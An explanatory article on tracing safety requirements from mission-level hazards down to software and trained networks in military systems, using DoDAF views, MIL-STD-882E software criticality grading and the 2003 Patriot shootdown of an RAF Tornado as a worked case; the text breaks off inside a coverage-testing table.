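# Top-down safety analysis of military systems with machine learning, from operational view to algorithm code

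## Safety analysis from mission to code: the basic ideas

In safety analysis, engineers look for ways a system could accidentally kill, injure or destroy, then change its design or how it is used until the remaining risk is acceptable. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates the discipline to around 1950, when engineers had to deal with the risks of space flight and some military equipment. Methods for software followed in the 1980s. A newer problem is the learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A typical example is an image classifier that tells people from bushes.

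One way to analyse a military system with a machine learning component is to start with the mission. The analyst asks what the force will do with its equipment and what could go wrong, then works out which part of the design has to prevent each accident. The analyst repeats this at each lower level of the design until the part in question is a piece of software. Engineers call this process of passing safety requirements down "flow-down". At every step, the analyst records which lower-level item addresses which higher-level one. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) applies this method to two fictional delivery robots in a US Navy exercise.

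The analysis starts far from the code because danger depends on use. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the same humanoid robot in a care home and a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force of its grip. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. Goodwin and Caceres (2022), in *System Analysis for Responsible Design of Modern AI/ML Systems*, make a similar complaint about machine learning from their experience at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. Developers tend to train and score an algorithm on a published set of benchmark data, and so never ask what consequences a false alarm or a missed detection would have for the operator or the people the system is used on. Goodwin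 and Caceres want developers to work out those consequences first, measure the performance of the whole system as its operator experiences it, and trace that performance back to each component.

### Describing the mission and the equipment separately

An analyst who starts from the mission needs a written description of it. Architects in the US Department of Defense have long written such descriptions using the Department of Defense Architecture Framework (DoDAF), a catalogue of numbered diagrams and tables. Two groups of these are relevant here, the operational views and the systems views.

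An operational view records who does what, where and with whom, but leaves out the equipment. The Department of Defense's *OV-5a*, the page on activity diagrams, defines an operational activity as work that the mission needs, whatever means the force uses to do it. Suppose an unmanned truck carries supplies from a depot to a unit in the field. The operational view has a box for the unit, a box for the depot, an arrow from the unit to the depot labeled "supply request", and an arrow back for the supplies. If the request travels through a radio relay on a hill, the relay does not appear. Under the framework's rules, given in the Department of Defense's *OV-2*, a message that goes from A through B to C is drawn as an arrow straight from A to C.

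A systems view of the same delivery shows the unit's radio, the relay, the depot's planning computer and the truck, with their connections and the functions each performs, such as "plan route", "detect obstacle" and "brake". The Department of Defense's *Systems Viewpoint* lists thirteen models of this kind, from a plain map of systems and interfaces to tables of performance measures. One of them, the *SV-6*, is the physical counterpart of an operational table of exchanges. The supply request would take one row in the operational table but two in the SV-6, one for radio to relay and one for relay to depot. The extra row matters for safety because a relay that delays a cancellation by ten minutes can put a truck on a road where nobody expects one, and only the systems view has a place to record this.

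The Department of Defense's *SV-5a* sets out a matrix that links the two families, with operational activities along one side and system functions along the other. An X marks each function that supports an activity. One activity may need several functions, each of which may also serve other activities. An empty row can expose a gap. For example, if the activity "keep people clear of the truck" has no X, no system function supports it. But according to the department's key, a blank cell can mean either that no system support is planned or that the activity and the function are unrelated, so a reader cannot tell an oversight from a decision from a single cell.

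DoDAF is still in use, but the Unified Architecture Framework (UAF), a standard from an industry consortium called the Object Management Group (OMG), is slowly replacing it. The Department of Defense's *DoDAF Architecture Framework Version 2.02* (2010) is still the version on the department's website. The systems pages there still refer to JCIDS, a requirements process that the department replaced in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. UAF grew out of the American, British and NATO military frameworks, according to OMG's *Unified Architecture Framework (UAF)*. The Department of Defense's *Mission Architecture Style Guide* (2025) states that UAF views "will eventually supersede DoDAF 2.02". More than a year later, the Department of War's *DoW Business Enterprise Architecture Guidebook* (2026) still offered DoDAF diagrams as options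 for describing business systems.

The change from DoDAF to UAF makes little difference to safety analysis. UAF can generate DoDAF-compliant views automatically, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Unified Architecture Framework (UAF)*. The split between mission and equipment also remains, under new names. Architects who follow the 2025 style guide first draw a "mission thread", a sequence of tasks that doesn't specify equipment, and then a "mission engineering thread", which assigns people and systems to those tasks.

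### Mishaps, hazards and the confidence that they are under control

The truck, the radios and the planning computer make up a system of systems, which is a group of separately managed systems that together do what none of them does alone. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's standard for system safety, defines the term slightly more widely, to include any interdependent systems connected to provide a capability. Separate management causes much of the trouble, because the office that buys the relay has little reason to know that a late message could endanger somebody on a road.

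A mishap, in the standard, is an event or series of events that causes unintentional death, injury or occupational illness, loss of or damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. Because the harm must be unintentional, a missile that destroys its intended target causes no mishap, but one that destroys a friendly aircraft by mistake does. Environmental damage also counts when it results from a planned event. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the definitions, explained that the drafters had added the word "unplanned" to the definition of a hazard to stress that mishaps are typically not planned. For the truck, the mishap is the collision with a person, and the hazard is the truck's moving towards a person without braking. Designers work on the hazard because that is what a design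 can remove or make rarer.

Contractors must follow these definitions whenever a contract calls for the standard. The standard also grades software by how much control it has over a hazard. The department issued this edition in 2012 and, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, amended it in September 2023.

The whole effort should produce assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In many industries, assurance is written up as a safety case, which McDermid and colleagues define as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. This confidence transfers poorly to other settings. A safety case for the truck on a fenced depot road gives almost no reason to think the same truck is safe in a village.

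### From the mishap down, or from the broken part up

A top-down analysis begins with the mishap, or the hazard just before it, and works towards causes, usually with a fault tree. For example, a truck hits a person if it is moving towards them and does not stop. It does not stop if the brakes fail or if the software does not apply them. The software does not apply them if the sensors miss the person or if the program mishandles a correct reading. Each "and" and "or" is a branching point in the tree. If the analyst has probabilities for the causes, they can combine them at these points using the rules of probability.

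Suppose the truck has two sensors and each misses one person in 100 in clear weather. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. Now suppose fog blinds both sensors in one encounter in 1,000. The chance of a double miss becomes about 0.001 + 0.0001, or eleven in 10,000, and fog accounts for ten of the eleven. McDermid and colleagues call this a common cause failure. A tree that omits the fog would underestimate the chance of a double miss by a factor of eleven.

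A bottom-up analysis, such as a failure modes and effects analysis, starts from the components. The engineer lists the ways each one can fail and traces each failure up to its effect on the system. For example, mud covers the sensor window, so the sensor reports a clear road and the truck drives on. This method can reveal dangers that nobody thought to put at the top of a fault tree. It is also laborious, since most of the failures listed lead to nothing worse than a late delivery, and it can miss harmful combinations because it usually considers failures one at a time. Top-down analysis covers only failures that could cause harm, but it depends on listing the right mishaps at the start. Engineers commonly do both analyses.

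Both methods were developed for parts that break, but a learned component can cause a mishap when nothing has broken. A network that mistakes a crouching soldier for a bush is computing exactly the function it learned in training. Top-down analysis has some advantage here, because an analyst can ask "how could the truck fail to stop for a person?" whether or not a part has failed. Car makers have met the same difficulty with automated driving. They now assess what McDermid and colleagues describe as the safety of the intended function, which means whether the system is safe when it works as its designers meant it to.

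### A chain of five links

Traceability means that a reader can use the records to go from a hazard to the requirement, design, code and test that address it, and back again. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the usual order of work: analyse the hazards, write safety requirements for the system and then for its software, build to those requirements, and check the result against them. For the truck, a shortened chain might look like this.

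| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Mishap | The truck hits and kills a person on the road. |
| Hazard | The truck moves towards a person without braking. |
| System requirement | From any speed up to 20 km/h, the truck shall stop at least 2 metres short of a person in its path. |
| Software requirement | When the range sensor reports an object in the path at 10 metres or less, the software shall command full braking within 0.1 seconds. |
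| Test | A tester feeds the software a reading of 9.9 metres and times the brake command. |

The figure of 10 metres comes from the link above it. At 20 km/h the truck covers about 5.6 metres a second. If sensing, computing and building up brake pressure together take half a second, it travels 2.8 metres before it begins to slow. If the brakes then slow it by 4 metres per second every second, it needs another 3.9 metres to stop. The total stopping distance is about 6.6 metres. Adding the required gap of 2 metres gives 8.6, which the engineer rounds up to 10.

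A safety officer can check what has been done about a danger by following the links down from the collision to a test with a date and a result. If the chain stops halfway, the officer should know before the truck goes on the road. Following the links upwards shows why something is there. Suppose the truck keeps stopping for a gatepost, and a programmer wants to change the 10 in the software to a 6. The software would still run, but the links lead up to the stopping distance and then to the person on the road. With only 6 metres of warning, the truck would still be doing about 8 km/h when it reached the person.

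A trace link records somebody's judgement that the lower-level item satisfies the higher-level one. Here, that judgement rests on the braking calculation. If the brakes are weaker on wet gravel than the calculation assumes, the truck could hit someone even though every link is in place.

### What happens to the chain in a trained network

In written code, specific lines implement the software requirement. A reviewer can find the line that compares the distance with 10 and the next line, which commands the brakes, and check both against the requirement.

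Suppose the range sensor also stops the truck for tall grass, and the engineers replace it with a camera and a neural network that has to brake for people and ignore grass. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel as a number. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. There may be millions of weights, and nobody chooses them one by one. They start out more or less random, and a training program repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts to reduce the errors on a set of labelled pictures.

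A reviewer could read every one of those weights without finding one that represents the requirement to brake for people. The weights that help distinguish a soldier from grass also help distinguish a wall from a shadow, and a change to one of them slightly alters many outputs. Even stating the requirement in terms the network works with is an unsolved problem. The National Academies illustrate it by asking how one would specify, for a vision model, that there is a car in an image.

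Engineers also cannot avoid the problem by trying every input. Nagy and Sivapragasam say this is possible in theory for some designs, but that even small ones would take too much computing time. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness has 256 to the power 10,000 possible forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Mathematical proofs can show, for instance, that no sufficiently small change to the pixels will alter a network's answer. But these proofs cover narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks, according to the National Academies, so engineers have to test on samples.

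The chain therefore has to end in something other than lines of code, and the closest substitute is the data. According to the National Academies, the training examples are in effect the specification of a learned component, so designers should state how much data the system needs for each situation it will meet, and how that data must vary. For the truck, the software requirement would become a permitted rate of misses and a description of the pictures, which would show people standing and crouching, in rain, at dusk, and half hidden by a vehicle. The test would become a count of misses on pictures not used in training. To be 95 per cent confident that the network misses fewer than one person in 1,000, the testers would need it to make no misses on about 3,000 independent pictures of people.

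An analysis that ends in a set of pictures gives weaker support than one that ends in a line of code, because no set of pictures covers every case and the specification is therefore always incomplete. The network may also have learned something other than what its trainers intended. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on the snow in the background, and test pictures with the same snow would not have revealed the problem. The National Academies want a separate team to specify and collect the test data, partly to make it less likely that the test and training data share such features by coincidence. Even then, the 3,000 pictures support the requirement only if they resemble what the camera will see on the road. Engineers cannot check some of the assumptions behind that resemblance before the truck is in service, above all those about kinds of objects nobody thought to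 photograph.

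## The 2003 Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado

A safety chain can also break in a system whose programmers wrote every rule by hand. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, that was returning from a mission over Iraq. The battery's computer had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The interceptor killed both crew members instantly.

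Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has launchers, a radar and a manned control station, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Its computers calculate the altitude, speed and path of each object the radar tracks, use these to classify what the object probably is, and show a matching icon on the crew's screen.

Two official inquiries published summaries. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry, which named eight contributory factors. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war (Defense Science Board, 2005), but its full report is classified.

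### The battery's mission and the sky above it

The Patriot units were deployed to stop tactical ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The computer's label was therefore very important, because a crew was not supposed to shoot at a target labelled as an aircraft but could fire on its own authority if the label showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The RAF board found that the battery had followed its rules of engagement, but that the rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from shooting down a misclassified friendly aircraft.

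Nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles over the same period. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Most anti-radiation missiles are launched from aircraft, so such an attack was less likely than it would have been against a stronger air force. Still, nobody could be sure in the first days of the war that Iraqi planes would stay on the ground.

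These proportions determine how good a classifier has to be. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in the war, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, counts only 11 engagements in which US Patriot units fired, so nearly one in five killed friendly aircrew. In a heavy attack with 500 incoming missiles and 500 friendly sorties, the same rate per sortie would give about a one in 40 chance of losing a single friendly aircraft. The calculation is crude, since many sorties never came near a battery, but it illustrates how a commander facing such an attack might accept an error rate that was much too high in the 2003 war.

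The Tornado's route was another operational matter. Its crew kept to the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, their base in Kuwait. The RAF board thought they might have flown a different route if those who wrote the procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were and which way they were likely to fire. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia was responsible for the airspace, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defences. The two headquarters had liaison staff, but the board still found a breakdown in planning and communication.

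### Aircraft, battery and headquarters

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had its own voice and data links, so they saw little beyond what their own radar picked up. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise ZG710 as friendly.

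They did have identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a coded signal and a transponder on the aircraft replies. IFF had an unencrypted form, Mode 1, which coalition aircraft used, and an encrypted form, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because of the missing link to headquarters. The crew could therefore challenge ZG710 only in Mode 4, and the aircraft did not answer.

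The fault was on the aircraft. Ground staff had tested its Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any challenge during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that set off no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedures for flying with a dead transponder. The board counted the absence of Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but it is uncertain how much they would have helped. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, it would not have answered a Mode 1 challenge either.

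US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to this failure, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, but treated the fault as one of eight factors. The wider record supports the RAF's view. According to the Defense Science Board, Mode 4 performed very poorly throughout the war and in many earlier training exercises. A design that depends on replies from equipment known to be unreliable needs another way to protect aircraft that do not reply.

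The crew were the last protection. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence, or less than ten seconds, according to Hawley, an engineering psychologist who reviewed the shootdowns for the Army. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew also had no independent check on the label. The software used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying a hostile missile, so the dead transponder contributed to the wrong label and then seemed to confirm it.

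### The criteria in the software

The Patriot computer compared each track's flight profile and other characteristics with programmed criteria. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, and the Ministry of Defence calls them "very broad". ZG710 met them as it began its descent. McCarthy's (2013) MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the airfield and then dives. On radar, this looks more like a missile than an ordinary approach does.

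The inquiries did not publish the actual limits, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the world's anti-radiation missiles dive at anything from 200 to 1,200 metres per second. Software that must recognise all of them has to accept that whole range, which includes the speed of a jet descending at 250 metres per second. If the only such missiles Iraq is known to have dive at 600 or more, the Army can raise the lower limit to 500, which excludes the jet but still covers every missile Iraq is expected to fire.

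The RAF board wanted this kind of change, concluding that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. But tighter criteria can miss real threats. A battery with a minimum speed of 500 would fail to recognise a slower missile that Iraq had acquired in secret. McCarthy therefore recommends criteria that are neither too broad nor too narrow. Choosing them requires intelligence about Iraq's weapons and an estimate of how many friendly jets will pass overhead, which a programmer at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, would not have had years in advance.

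The firing logic had a similar history. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) reports that an engineer at the prime contractor told him the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in the lower, more crowded sky, where mistaken identity is much more likely. The public summaries do not make clear whether the battery was in automatic mode that night. According to the RAF's account, the crew launched the missile, while the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic".

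### What a flow-down would have exposed

An analyst working down from the mission would start with the mishap, a Patriot killing friendly aircrew. One hazard is that the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile while the Patriot crew have permission to fire at missiles. At the systems level, this requires that no friendly aircraft on a normal approach to a coalition base shall meet the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, even if its transponder is not working. At the algorithm level, someone then has to set the limits for those criteria using the list of Iraqi missiles and the published approaches, and test them against recorded flights. The board's findings suggest that this last step was missing, since the Iraqi threat was known but the limits in the computer had not been changed to reflect it.

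McCarthy did this kind of analysis afterwards, using a method for accidents that can happen without any component failing. He derived requirements from the hazards, then examined what each level of command had done to meet those requirements. In his account, battalion headquarters would normally have sent information about the local threat over the data link. With the link down, headquarters could still have passed instructions by voice through the neighbouring battery, and the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand. The RAF's public summary doesn't mention this option. If McCarthy is right, the Army could have corrected the criteria before the flight without changing any code.

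The same analysis should have caught the problem with the flight procedures, since a diagram of the approach routes and the batteries' arcs of fire would have shown that they crossed. It should also have revealed that a battery without its data link and Mode 1 codes depended on a single form of identification. Although an analyst could not have predicted that the communications equipment would arrive late, they could have asked what the battery should be allowed to do without it.

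Patriot's designers were building a system for use anywhere in the world, and a careful flow-down from that mission would have led them to the same broad criteria. Those criteria were wrong for Iraq in 2003, but an analyst could have discovered that only once the Army knew it was going there. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, blames a development process that fixed the requirements at the start and got soldiers' feedback only at the end. It argues that earlier and repeated feedback could have shown the designers that the targeting algorithms had to be adaptable to the local threat. This is a fair objection to a flow-down that engineers do only once. To be useful here, the analysis would have had to require resetting the criteria for each deployment and name someone to check that it had been done.

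A top-down analysis can produce the requirement that a crew must know when their IFF transponder has failed, but finding out that one kind of power failure gives no warning requires a bottom-up analysis of the equipment. The RAF later recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

Crew training is harder still, because a written requirement that operators shall recognise false alarms does not give a crew the skill or the nerve to doubt a screen that shows a missile coming at them. The Army had in effect relied on such a requirement. According to Hawley, operational tests before the war had shown that the system misclassified tracks, and software upgrades did not fully fix this. The Army assumed that operators would compensate and never tested whether they could. Crew training and procedures did not reflect the known weakness either.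 A trace table could have listed "operator overrides wrong classification" against the hazard and looked complete, so someone would have had to ask for the test result to discover that there was none.

The Army's response to the Tornado accident created another gap between levels. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so batteries put their launchers on standby but left their computers in automatic mode. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers brought to ready, meaning only to prepare. But in automatic mode, a launcher that became ready would fire. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The commanders had introduced the standby rule without making sure that the officer giving the orders knew, or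 would remember under pressure, that bringing a launcher to ready in automatic mode would let it fire.

### Written rules and learned ones

The Patriot classifier applied criteria written by people, not learned from data, but writers on military AI still use the case. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* opens with it. The operational and systems parts of the case also largely apply to machine learning, because a battery with a neural network would have had the same missing radio link, the same silent transponder and the same rule that allowed it to fire based on a label.

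The comparison is weaker at the level of the algorithm. Because the Patriot's criteria were explicit, the RAF board could say that the Tornado's flight profile had met them and that they were too broad, and could identify the information that should have narrowed them. A reviewer before the war could have compared the limits with a list of Iraqi missiles and quickly seen the mismatch.

If engineers had instead trained a network on radar tracks of anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, it could have made the same mistake for much the same reason. But there would have been no lower speed limit for a reviewer to find or a crew to raise. To account for Iraq having only certain missiles, the engineers would have had to choose the training tracks accordingly or write a separate rule that could overrule the network. Retraining for Iraq might also have changed how the network labelled tracks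 unrelated to Iraqi missiles, so the engineers would have had to repeat their tests on all of those tracks, possibly with the battery already on its way to Kuwait.

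## How the US military safety standard turns a mishap into work on code

When the Patriot battery shot down ZG710 in 2003, the US military's safety standard had no task for working out how each function of a system could go wrong, and none for finding hazards that arise only between systems. The next edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), added both tasks and a way of grading software. An analyst using it starts with a possible death and ends with a list of jobs for programmers and testers.

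The standard also ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard. Designers should eliminate the hazard if they can. If they can't, they should change the design to make the mishap rarer or less severe, then add protective devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. Where a mishap could kill, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone, which is roughly how the Army had dealt with Patriot's known tendency to misclassify tracks.

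### From a death to a number

The grading starts with severity. A catastrophic mishap could kill or totally disable someone, do significant and irreversible damage to the environment, or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could leave someone partly disabled for life, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and anything less severe is negligible. Severity depends on what could happen, so a truck that might run someone over has a catastrophic hazard even if most of its collisions would only cause bruises.

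For hardware, the analyst combines severity with probability to get a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. In the standard's example scale, a probability of at least one in ten is "frequent", and one between one in a million and one in 1,000 is "remote". A catastrophic mishap is a high risk if it is frequent and a serious risk if it is remote. The risk level depends heavily on what the analyst counts. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, which is a remote mishap and a serious risk if the analyst counts the some 41,000 sorties flown, but a frequent mishap and a high risk if the analyst counts the 11 engagements by US units. The Department of Defense accepts many bases for the count, including flight hours and missile firings, and requires each programme to record its definitions.

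For software, the analyst replaces probability with the amount of control the software has over the hazard, using five software control categories. The department considers the failure probability of a single software function difficult to determine at best, and impossible to estimate from historical data because most software is written for one particular application.

Category 1, "autonomous", covers software that controls dangerous hardware when nothing else could detect a problem and intervene safely. The supply truck's braking software belongs here if no other device or person could stop the truck in time. Category 2, "semi-autonomous", covers software that controls such hardware but leaves independent safety mechanisms time to intervene. It also covers displays that tell an operator to act immediately to prevent a mishap. Category 3, "redundant fault tolerant", covers software whose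 commands a person or another system must complete, in a system with redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition. Category 4, "influential", covers software that provides information to help an operator decide, but that nobody has to act on to avoid a mishap. Category 5 covers software with no bearing on safety, such as a program that logs the truck's fuel use.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, category 2 fits the classifier better than category 3. An analyst might have chosen category 3 because an operator had to authorise each shot, but that category also requires redundant, independent sources of information, which the crew didn't have. If the crew really had less than ten seconds, category 1 fits better.

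Severity and control category together give the software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then determines the level of rigor, which is the minimum analysis and testing the software must receive. It also determines the risk the programme must record if it leaves any of this work undone.

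| Index | Analyse | Test | Risk if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety tests | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety tests | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety tests | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing further | Safety tests | Low |
| 5 | Nothing | None | None |

The truck's braking software falls in category 1 if it alone controls the brakes. Because the mishap is catastrophic, the index is then 1, and engineers must analyse everything down to the code.

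Now suppose the designers add a range finder and a bumper switch, each with its own connection to the brakes, and the truck can move off only when a remote operator confirms the software's command. If the reviewers accept that these protections are independent and cover every hazardous condition, the software moves to category 3. The mishap is still catastrophic, but the index is now 2. The programme no longer has to analyse the code, and if it skips the work that is still required, it records a serious risk instead of a high one. The braking software may not have changed, so any gain in safety must come from the added protections.

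An index of 1 means that the software needs the most scrutiny, not that the design is bad. The engineers assess the risk afterwards from what they find. In the standard's example criteria, a software defect is a high risk if it can lead directly to a catastrophic mishap. It is a serious risk if one independent interlock or human action remains to prevent the mishap, a medium risk if two remain, and a low risk if three remain.

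The standard also allows a programme to leave the work undone. The programme manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal risk assessment so that an authorised official can accept the risk. If the risk is high or serious, a representative of the future users must agree before the official accepts it. A programme short of money can therefore field unexamined braking software, provided it labels the risk correctly and an official accepts it.

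### The analyses that supply the functions

Someone has to identify a safety-significant software function before anyone can grade it. The standard describes several hazard analyses for this, but a contractor has to perform them only if the contract names them. The grading rules, like the definitions, are binding. A careless contract can therefore require a grade for every safety-significant software function without requiring the analysis that would identify those functions.

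That analysis is the functional hazard analysis. The standard outlines its contents, and the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) turns them into steps. The analyst breaks the system into parts and lists what each part is specified to do and what the analyst thinks it could do. The second list matters most for commercial components, which may have functions that nobody on the programme asked for.

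The analyst then considers four ways in which each function could fail. For the truck's "apply brakes", they might look like this:

- The brakes don't come on when a person is in the road.
- They come on, but too weakly to stop the truck.
- They come on out of sequence, for instance before the truck has cut power to the wheels.
- They come on at the wrong time, perhaps half a second late.

The analyst gives each failure its own consequence and severity, and gives the function the worst of those severities. A function is safety-significant if its failure could cause a mishap. The analyst assigns each such function to hardware, software or a person, then maps each software function to particular modules and gives it a control category and an index. Where the design lacks protection, the analyst writes a new requirement. The team repeats all this as the design matures, because early on the analyst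 may be able to say only that "the software" does the braking.

A subsystem hazard analysis examines one part of the system, such as the braking unit. It checks that the unit's detailed specification includes the higher-level requirements, and it looks for causes of hazards that nobody had noticed, including timing errors, design errors and hazards introduced by the protective measures. People count as components, with their own inputs and outputs. In these terms, a Patriot operator who had a few seconds and one icon to go on was a component with poor input. A separate system hazard analysis examines the connections between subsystems in the same way.

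The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities advise analysts who draw a fault tree with probabilities at this stage to set the probability of software failure to one. Suppose the truck has a bumper switch that backs up its braking software and fails once in 1,000 encounters. If the software is assumed to fail every time, the tree gives one collision in 1,000 encounters with the switch and a collision in every encounter without it. These figures show how much of the truck's safety depends on the software, but they don't predict accidents.

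A system-of-systems hazard analysis looks for hazards that no single system has alone, such as a late radio message that sends a truck down a road where people are working. The contractor must trace each hazard to a place in the architecture, an interface, the data involved and the organisations responsible. The organisations can be the hardest to identify, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that it can be difficult to determine who owns a complex system of systems. It also advises regrading old software that becomes part of a new combination of systems, since a planning program that once only printed schedules may now be sending out driverless trucks. Its guidance table marks this analysis as not applicable in the earliest phase of a programme, when officials are still choosing what kind of equipment to buy, so an analyst who wants to start from the mission would have to ask for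 it sooner.

### Following a requirement into the code

These analyses produce safety requirements, which the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities sort into three groups by what they do. Some, such as "issue fire command", contribute to the danger without reducing it. Others are generic good practice from earlier programmes, such as the requirement that a system start up in a known safe state. Those in the third group are meant to block a particular cause of a particular hazard. The engineers tag all the requirements so that safety staff notice any later change to them.

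The guide then sets out three tracing steps, to be done before formal software testing so that nobody discovers an untested requirement at the last minute. Engineers first trace each safety requirement to the part of the architecture that carries it out. They then trace it back from the design and test evidence to the hazard record, to show that the hazard has been dealt with. Finally, they trace it to the code that implements it, which for the truck is the comparison with 10 metres.

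The level of rigor determines how much tracing a programme must do. Under the guide's preferred table of tasks, software at every level needs links from its safety requirements to its architecture. Software at levels 3, 2 and 1 also needs links to the code. At levels 2 and 1, every safety-significant requirement must also be linked to a test case, and every test case to a requirement. The buyer and developer may agree to change the table if they record why.

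Level 1 software then goes through a code-level safety analysis. The team picks the functions to examine, finds the modules that implement them, and sets objectives, such as checking the accuracy of an equation or the handling of bad input. The values and data ranges for these checks should come from how the system will be used.

Then the reviewers read the code. They check whether the programmer interpreted the requirement correctly, whether the timing and sequence are right, whether the logic is as simple as it can be, and whether the module contains dead code or does anything unintended. In the truck's code, they might find that the distance arrives in feet but the program compares it with 10 metres. The truck would then treat a person 9 metres away as if they were 29.5 metres away and keep going.

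Apart from the baseline work every programme does, the guide's table has 53 tasks for level 1, 48 for level 2, 37 for level 3 and 26 for level 4. The truck's move from index 1 to index 2 therefore removes five tasks: tracing every path through the safety functions, confirming that every variable and statement behaves in a predefined way, walking through the code in detail, inspecting it for faults, and achieving modified condition/decision coverage, a measure of test coverage.

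### What the grading can't do for a trained network

The standard defines software as computer instructions together with the data that let a computer do its work, so a network's weights count as software. The grading applies to them too, because neither severity nor control depends on how the software was made. A neural network with sole control of the truck's brakes gets an index of 1, as a written program would. Problems arise with the work that this index requires.

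The five tasks that separate level 1 from level 2 are all ways of examining the logic of written code. For example, one rule is that every variable must have a predefined behaviour. In the written braking program, a variable called "distance" holds the distance to the nearest object, and a reviewer can check that it always does. A network's weights are also variables, but nobody defined their behaviour.

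A code review would still be worthwhile for the software around the network. A programmer may have swapped the red and blue channels of the camera image, or let an old picture stay in memory when the camera freezes. Either mistake could make a good network miss people, and a reviewer could find both. But the arithmetic that runs the network can be correct even when the network confuses soldiers with bushes.

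Coverage testing fails for a related reason. Coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. Suppose the truck's written rule is to brake if an object is within 10 metres and the truck is moving, or if an operator presses the stop button. The weakest measure, statement coverage, requires only that the tests run every line. Modified condition/decision coverage requires the tests to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself.

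There are eight combinations of the three conditions, but four tests are enough:

| Object within 10 m | Truck moving | Stop button pressed | Should brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

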